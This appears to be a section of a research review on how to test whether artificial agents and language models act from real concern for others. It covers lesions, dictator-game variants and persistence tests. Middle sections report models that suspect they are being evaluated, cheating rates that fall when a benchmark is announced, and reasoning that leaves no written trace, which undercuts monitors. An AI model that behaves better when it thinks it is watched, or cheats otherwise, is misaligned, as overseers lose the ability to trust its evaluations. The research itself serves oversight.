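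An experimenter can test whether an agent helps only to relieve its own distress by giving it an easier way to escape that distress, such as covering its sensor. Batson gave a similar choice to the students who watched Elaine. But an agent might ignore the escape because it doesn't know that it works. The experimenter should therefore first teach the agent to cover its sensor against something unrelated, such as a glare that lowers its reward, and check that it does so reliably. If the agent then leaves the sensor uncovered and helps its partner, it is unlikely to have ignored the escape because it didn't know that covering the sensor works.

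A lesion can identify the component that produces the help, if helping stops while the agent can still do everything that helping requires. Sanyal's experiment is a good example. Switching off the coupling left the planner and the available actions unchanged. The agent still fetched the food, but ate it. A lesion that left the agent unable to carry food would also have stopped the help, but without revealing its cause. The earlier tests are still needed to interpret the result, because a component that responds to the colour red could pass this one.

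The most demanding test is whether an agent keeps helping during further training that no longer rewards help. The experimenter would remove the empathy term, continue training on the task alone and count the episodes until the agent stops helping. This test needs a control because habits also take time to fade, as the rats at the empty box showed. A second agent would learn, for the same reward, to make an equally long detour to a switch that benefits nobody, and would then lose that reward too. If helping lasted much longer than the useless detour, habit alone would not explain it.

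This last test may be too strict as a requirement. Most learning algorithms are designed to remove behaviour that lowers the reward, so an agent that fails may have had an altruistic aim and lost it during further training. Passing would still be strong evidence that the aim does not depend on continued reward. Persistence is also valuable only if the aim is good, because a harmful aim that survived further training would be harder to correct.

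### When the training text contains the answers

A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the dictator game, Batson's experiments and rats opening doors, so the model can reproduce the behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of concern whether or not it has any concern for others. Philosophers who write about machine sentience call this the gaming problem. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a model can pick up the behaviour by learning to predict human text. A grid-world agent can't imitate what people say about altruism, because it hasn't been trained on text about it.

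In the 17 choices that Andric gave 24 models, a model could score as altruistic by picking the answer people would admire, whether or not it was concerned for others. In one, a stranger is drowning and the options are to wait for help or swim out. A poor swimmer who goes in may become a second victim, so the option scored as altruistic sounds heroic but may not help. Andric required single-letter answers to stop models from rationalising, but a model can still pick the letter that people would admire. Andric acknowledges that many of the scenarios carry strong norms about which answer is socially desirable.

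Andric proposes using the gap between a model's self-rating and its choices as a standard measure of alignment. Developers could close the average gap without making models more generous, by training them to rate themselves about 12 points lower while their choices stayed the same.

A better approach is to find situations where imitation and concern lead to different choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes versions of the dictator game in which the experimenter multiplies whatever the model gives by 4 or by 0.25. These versions could separate three explanations for an even split. The table shows how much of $100 a model would give under each explanation, assuming for the last row that it weights the recipient's money at 0.4 and its own at 0.6.

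| What determines the choice | Gift multiplied by 4 | Gift multiplied by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar answer, "half" | $50 | $50 |
| A preference for equal final amounts | $20 | $80 |
| Concern for the recipient's total | $100 | $0 |

With a multiplier of 4, giving $20 leaves both players with $80. A model that weights the recipient's money at 0.4 would give everything, because each dollar it gives up is worth 0.6 and the $4 the recipient gets is worth 1.6. With a multiplier of 0.25, the recipient's gain is worth only 0.1, so the model would keep its money. Real preferences may be less extreme, since an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. But concern should still make the model give more when giving does more good, while a preference for equality would make it give less.

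That study used these games for another purpose, to check whether its steering vector still worked, and the vector did raise giving. Comparing the amounts given at the two multipliers with the three patterns in the table would help identify what the vector represents. Since these versions of the game are now published, a new test would need different numbers and a different story, such as dividing computing time between the model's own task and another agent's.

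Researchers could also remove descriptions of helping from the training text and test whether a model still learns to help from its own experience. This would be the cleanest solution to the gaming problem, but removing them all would be hard because they appear even in recipes and software manuals, as well as in novels. A model trained without any of them might also be unable to interpret the experimenter's requests.

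### Models that suspect a test

People may behave better than usual when they know a psychologist is watching, and recent language models often consider that someone may be testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes this and other obstacles to oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of episodes in one set of pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技.

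A model may consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may behave no differently. But at that rate, only about 40 in 1,000 episodes would contain no sign of suspicion, which leaves researchers few episodes for comparison. Those episodes probably also differ in other ways, for example by being simpler or more realistic, so a difference in behaviour could have several causes.

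An agent's assumptions about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than any suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which agents must decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

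They also found that all six models they studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Some of the largest gaps were in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Suspecting a test therefore doesn't always make a model look better than it is. For example, a model that mistook a dictator game for a test of maximising its score might keep all the money, even though it would have shared in ordinary use.

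In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) placed models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

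Both experiments concern safety and cheating, but researchers could use the same method to study generosity. They could give a model the same allocation task several times, describing it as a test of generosity, a test of profit-making, a test of arithmetic, or ordinary work with no mention of a test. A model concerned about the recipient should give similar amounts each time, as long as it believes the recipient is real. If the amount changes to match the description, the model is probably giving whatever answer it thinks the tester wants.

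In a test, usually nobody receives the money a model gives away, and a model that works this out has no reason to be generous even if it cares about people. Researchers could reduce this problem by making the consequences real and letting the model check them, for example with a second agent whose task visibly stalls when that agent runs out of computing time.

Reading a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test is also becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also suspect a test, or work out what the tester wants, without writing it down.

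### What internal evidence can add

Researchers can look for unspoken suspicion in a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One copy receives a list of activations from the model under study and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

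During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A researcher testing for altruism could use them to exclude such cases. A stronger test would suppress the internal features that represent a suspected test and measure whether the model still gives as much. If generosity fell, suspicion would have been part of its cause. The researcher would also have to check that the suppression had not impaired the model's understanding of the task.

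Evidence from inside the model can also show what a choice depends on. Suppose an internal feature tracks how much the recipient needs the money, has the same effect in newly invented stories, and has no effect when the model divides money between two accounts of its own. That would be better evidence of concern than a feature that makes the word "equal" more likely. The model could still be portraying a generous character, since a good portrayal would also track the recipient's needs. Finding the same effect in ordinary work, without a persona or a story, would weaken that objection.

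Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training doesn't directly reward descriptions of a model's activity for being faithful or even readable, only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, so a description could be useful overall and still contain a false detail. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. A researcher would need the same kind of check before treating a description that mentioned "wanting to help" as evidence of a motive.

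In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's activity into text is more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Detecting an altruistic motive is probably harder than detecting that a model suspects it is being tested, because researchers have no agreed example of such a motive in a machine to check their tools against.

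### How the main systems score

The table applies the six kinds of evidence to the main systems. "True by construction" means the design guaranteed, or almost guaranteed, the result.

| System | Cost without return | New means and needs | Sign and need separated | Cheaper escape | Specific lesion | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues' vat agent | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | True by construction | Not run |
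| Zhao and colleagues' distress agent | Passed | Not run | Failed, but passed with an added check | Not run | Failed | Not run |
| Yoshida and Man's coupled agents | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | True by construction | Not run |
| Sanyal's planner | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed | Not run |
| Albarracin and colleagues' game players | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | True by construction | True by construction |
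| Carauleanu and colleagues' overlap-trained language models | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B with altered features | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passed | Not run |
| Abels and colleagues' three language models | Not run | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

The passes in the cost column count only task rewards. Someone who treats the empathic or coupled reward as compensation would reject all five passes. Yoshida and Man's result is open to a further objection, because a partner's failure ends the episode, which gives even a selfish Possessor a reason to help, though a weak one. Albarracin and colleagues' agents pass most clearly, since those with enough concern kept cooperating even with a partner that always defected.

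None of the artificial agents passes the test of helping by new means and meeting new needs. Tong and colleagues trained their agent separately in each layout. Sanyal's planner finds the sequence of fetching, carrying and passing by itself, but passing food is one of its listed actions and hunger is the only need it can detect. The overlap-trained models met new stories, but Bob always wanted the same thing as the model, so the stories didn't test whether a model could serve a different need.

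Abels and colleagues' models fail because they showed concern for others in preference tests but almost none in the games. A defender could argue that the models had nobody to be concerned about in the games, because their partner was run by a program.

In ten trials, Zhao and colleagues' agent went 63 times to help a partner that was faking distress. An added check stopped this, but the deception was crude, and the researchers did not report how often the agent then ignored real distress. In Sanyal's shuffled-partner lesion, the agent received only the false value and had no way to respond correctly, so the two tests are not comparable.

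The judgements in the lesion column are the most debatable. When Tong and colleagues, Yoshida and Man, and Albarracin and colleagues removed the term that gives weight to the other's condition, they also removed the only substantial reason to help in the tasks that mattered. Switching off the coupling in Sanyal's agent did much the same. Sanyal's experiment still passes because it altered a finished agent, included a sham lesion, and showed that a false partner signal also abolished helping while the agent could still feed itself. Zhao and colleagues' agent fails because inhibiting its emotion neurons also weakened its response to its own distress, and it then did worse than a plain DQN at clearing snow.

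Llama only partly passes the test. Changing its reasoning-related features reduced giving far more than changing randomly chosen features did, but most of the giving remained, and the reasoning-related features may represent equal division rather than concern for others.

In the last column, Albarracin and colleagues' agents kept cooperating while they learned about their partners, but that learning could not change λ. Sanyal's planner doesn't learn, so it can't be trained further. Testing the other systems would require little more than removing a reward term and continuing training.
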